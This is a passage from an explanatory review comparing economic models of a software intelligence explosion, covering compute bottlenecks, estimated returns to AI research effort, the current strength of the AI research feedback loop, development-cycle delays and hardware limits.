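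His most important argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so the bottleneck disappears.

This works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability. If they always need to test ideas near the frontier, they will use the efficiency gains to run bigger or better experiments rather than more of them. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. That counts against a strict limit, but laboratories also hired many more researchers in those years,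 which could have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

Davidson also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, when they could improve every part of the software, stop failing experiments early and design much better ones. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, but accepting a σ of 0.5 or 0.7 means accepting a ceiling that low. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as generating better training data or giving models better tools, and a laboratory could choose whichever needs the fewest chips.

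He concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so limited compute would do little to slow an explosion at first but could stop it later. He gives a tentative 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the usual estimate of 3x a year, algorithmic progress would take more than ten years to produce the same gain.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

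Tadepalli leaves experiments aside and asks whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough to cause an explosion. His model has four parts:

1. AI research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do some. The share that AI can do is its **capability**.
2. On those tasks, each unit of compute does a certain amount of research work, which is AI's **efficiency**. Doing the same task better also counts as greater efficiency.
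3. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 in his main estimate, so a shortage of work on some tasks holds back the whole.
4. Research improves AI technology, which raises both capability and efficiency, but each improvement takes more research than the last.

Greater efficiency can't cause an explosion unless AI also becomes capable of more tasks. If AI could never do more than 80% of the tasks, people would still have to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, with σ = 0.61, even unlimited AI labour would then raise research to at most (1 − 0.8)^(−1/(1 − 0.61)), or about 62 times what people could do alone. If σ were zero, the limit would be five times, as in Amdahl's law.

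Greater capability alone can't keep expanding a laboratory's research workforce, because the laboratory would have to spread the same chips over more tasks. If its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people, it has the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers until efficiency improves. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers.

He measures the return on research effort for each condition from recent growth rates. In his main estimate, AI's efficiency at fixed tasks improves about 2.5x a year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4x a year. On a log scale, efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as staff. Doubling research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the 2 times needed to keep the process going.

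Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that long tasks become rarer at a steady rate, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Chips wouldn't increase in a software explosion, so he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributes to software. Doubling research effort then raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, a return of 3.45.

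| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The last row determines whether there is an explosion, since both returns have to be above one. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs chosen at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, and 49% ended in an explosion. He stresses that this is not a 49% probability. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data are too poor to support a precise forecast.

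The more reliable result is that efficiency is probably the tighter limit, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but they occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. In the main estimate, efficiency has to improve faster than about 2.4x a year, the growth rate of laboratory staff. Some published estimates of algorithmic progress are above that rate and others are below it.

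An "explosion" in Tadepalli's sense could begin too slowly for anyone to notice if the return is only slightly above 1. With a return of 1.07, the model's long-run equation implies that doubling cumulative research speeds up progress by only 5%, compared with 41% for a return of 1.5.

The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute used for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. The omission also affects the estimates, because laboratories were getting many more chips for experiments during the years they cover, and some of the efficiency gains probably depended on those chips. If a tenth of the gains did, the return on efficiency with a fixed number of chips would be 0.96, which is below the threshold for an explosion.

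Other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. An AI that chose experiments better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research taste. The model also doesn't cover full automation, because people in it always do some of the work, though their share keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli suggests that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion could try to slow efficiency gains, since lowering their return by about 6% would be enough in his main estimate. That would be difficult in practice because every AI company wants efficient software for ordinary commercial reasons, and inspectors can't count algorithms as they can count chips.

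### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop at present, while people still do much of the research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above one:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about 3x a year, so they put this at one.
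- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the extra research effort that a company gets from each additional point on the index.

There is almost no direct evidence for the effect of capability on research, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. If the return to research is one, the 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, which means each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

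They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later put their own gain from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required at least a ninefold gain.

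Even 9% is probably too high, because it is based on the staff's own estimate of their gain. A twofold gain, which is closer to the outside estimate of a researcher's output, would give about 4%.

Even with the loop below the threshold, AI could make progress much faster without causing an explosion, as long as people and chips kept producing the initial improvements. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is about 0.6, so each improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total is 2.5 times the original.

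Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to get stronger, because a given gain in capability seems to help research more than it used to. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't normally divert that much compute from other research unless it found the AI's work valuable.

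Some evidence also suggests that research by AI agents hits diminishing returns quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain and kept finding more. The agents' spending curve comes from a single run, so the exact point where progress stopped may not mean much.

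AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI cuts that half to nothing, the run still needs half its original compute, and progress stops until someone improves the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think that AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of algorithm design, without becoming equally useful in the wider economy.

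### Where the answers diverge

| | Limits on research in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, compute version | Labour and research compute | An explosion is possible |
| Whitfill and Wu, experiments version | Labour and near-frontier experiments | Compute prevents one, unless ideas get easier to find |
| Forethought (Davidson) | Labour and research compute | 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year |
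| Tadepalli | Human and AI labour | An explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Labour, AI use and experiments, combined | Loop too weak now, but getting stronger |

All of these models imply that handing AI research over to AI would cause an explosion only if the research also yields more than it uses up. The estimates of that return are very close to the dividing line, at 1.07 for Tadepalli's efficiency condition and 1 for Cunningham and colleagues. Their conclusions seem to differ mainly because they cover different times. Cunningham and colleagues include how little AI adds to research today, while Tadepalli's conditions describe what happens once AI does nearly all of it.

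The largest disagreement is over how big experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, more efficient software will let them run more experiments on the same chips, and compute will be a loose limit. If they need tests near the scale of frontier models, a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration however clever the AI researchers are. Evidence that the best algorithms show their advantage only in large runs makes experimental compute the most likely constraint to bind next, though it might not bind until research is several times faster.

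In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people think. Laboratories could find out much more than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would ask managers how much faster their team would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, labour and compute are strong complements.

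### What software can't hurry

No matter how capable the AI doing the research is, an improvement speeds up later research only after someone has trained and tested a model that includes it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) studies how this delay affects self-improvement. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and improvements build on themselves when this ratio is above one. Adding chips or staff makes progress faster but doesn't by itself raise the ratio above one.

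The length of the development cycle then limits how fast the loop can accelerate. If Burtsev's measure is 1.5, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold in each cycle. A four-month cycle would limit growth to about 3.4-fold a year, however much research the company does in between. If a 90-day legal wait like the one Amodei proposes stretched the cycle to seven months, the maximum would fall to about twofold a year.

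Companies can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. If two laboratories each have a measure of 0.7 from their own work and learn enough from each other to add 0.4, the combined measure is 1.1, and improvements begin to build on themselves across the industry. Publishing discoveries could therefore help to start an explosion, and keeping them secret could slow one. Burtsev also finds that an explosion can end by itself, because the measure falls as the remaining improvements get harder.

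Hardware takes much longer to improve than software. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two feedback loops besides the one in software, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Both would loosen the limit on compute, but they depend on physical work. If a chip takes two years to design and one year to manufacture and test, designing it instantly still leaves a one-year wait. A completely new chip factory takes three to five years, most of it spent on construction, installing machines and learning to run them reliably.

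Companies can use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, but they can't use it to make concrete set faster or persuade people to accept a data centre next door. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI could write better planning applications, but developers would still have to wait for the hearings.

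A software intelligence explosion might use up the possible gains in software before any new chip factory opened. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden think software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reached its effective limits. At the usual estimate of 3x a year, that would take about 13 to 34 years. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, it would take 15 months to three and a half years. Chips would then limit AI again, because a factory that took four years to build would not have opened yet.
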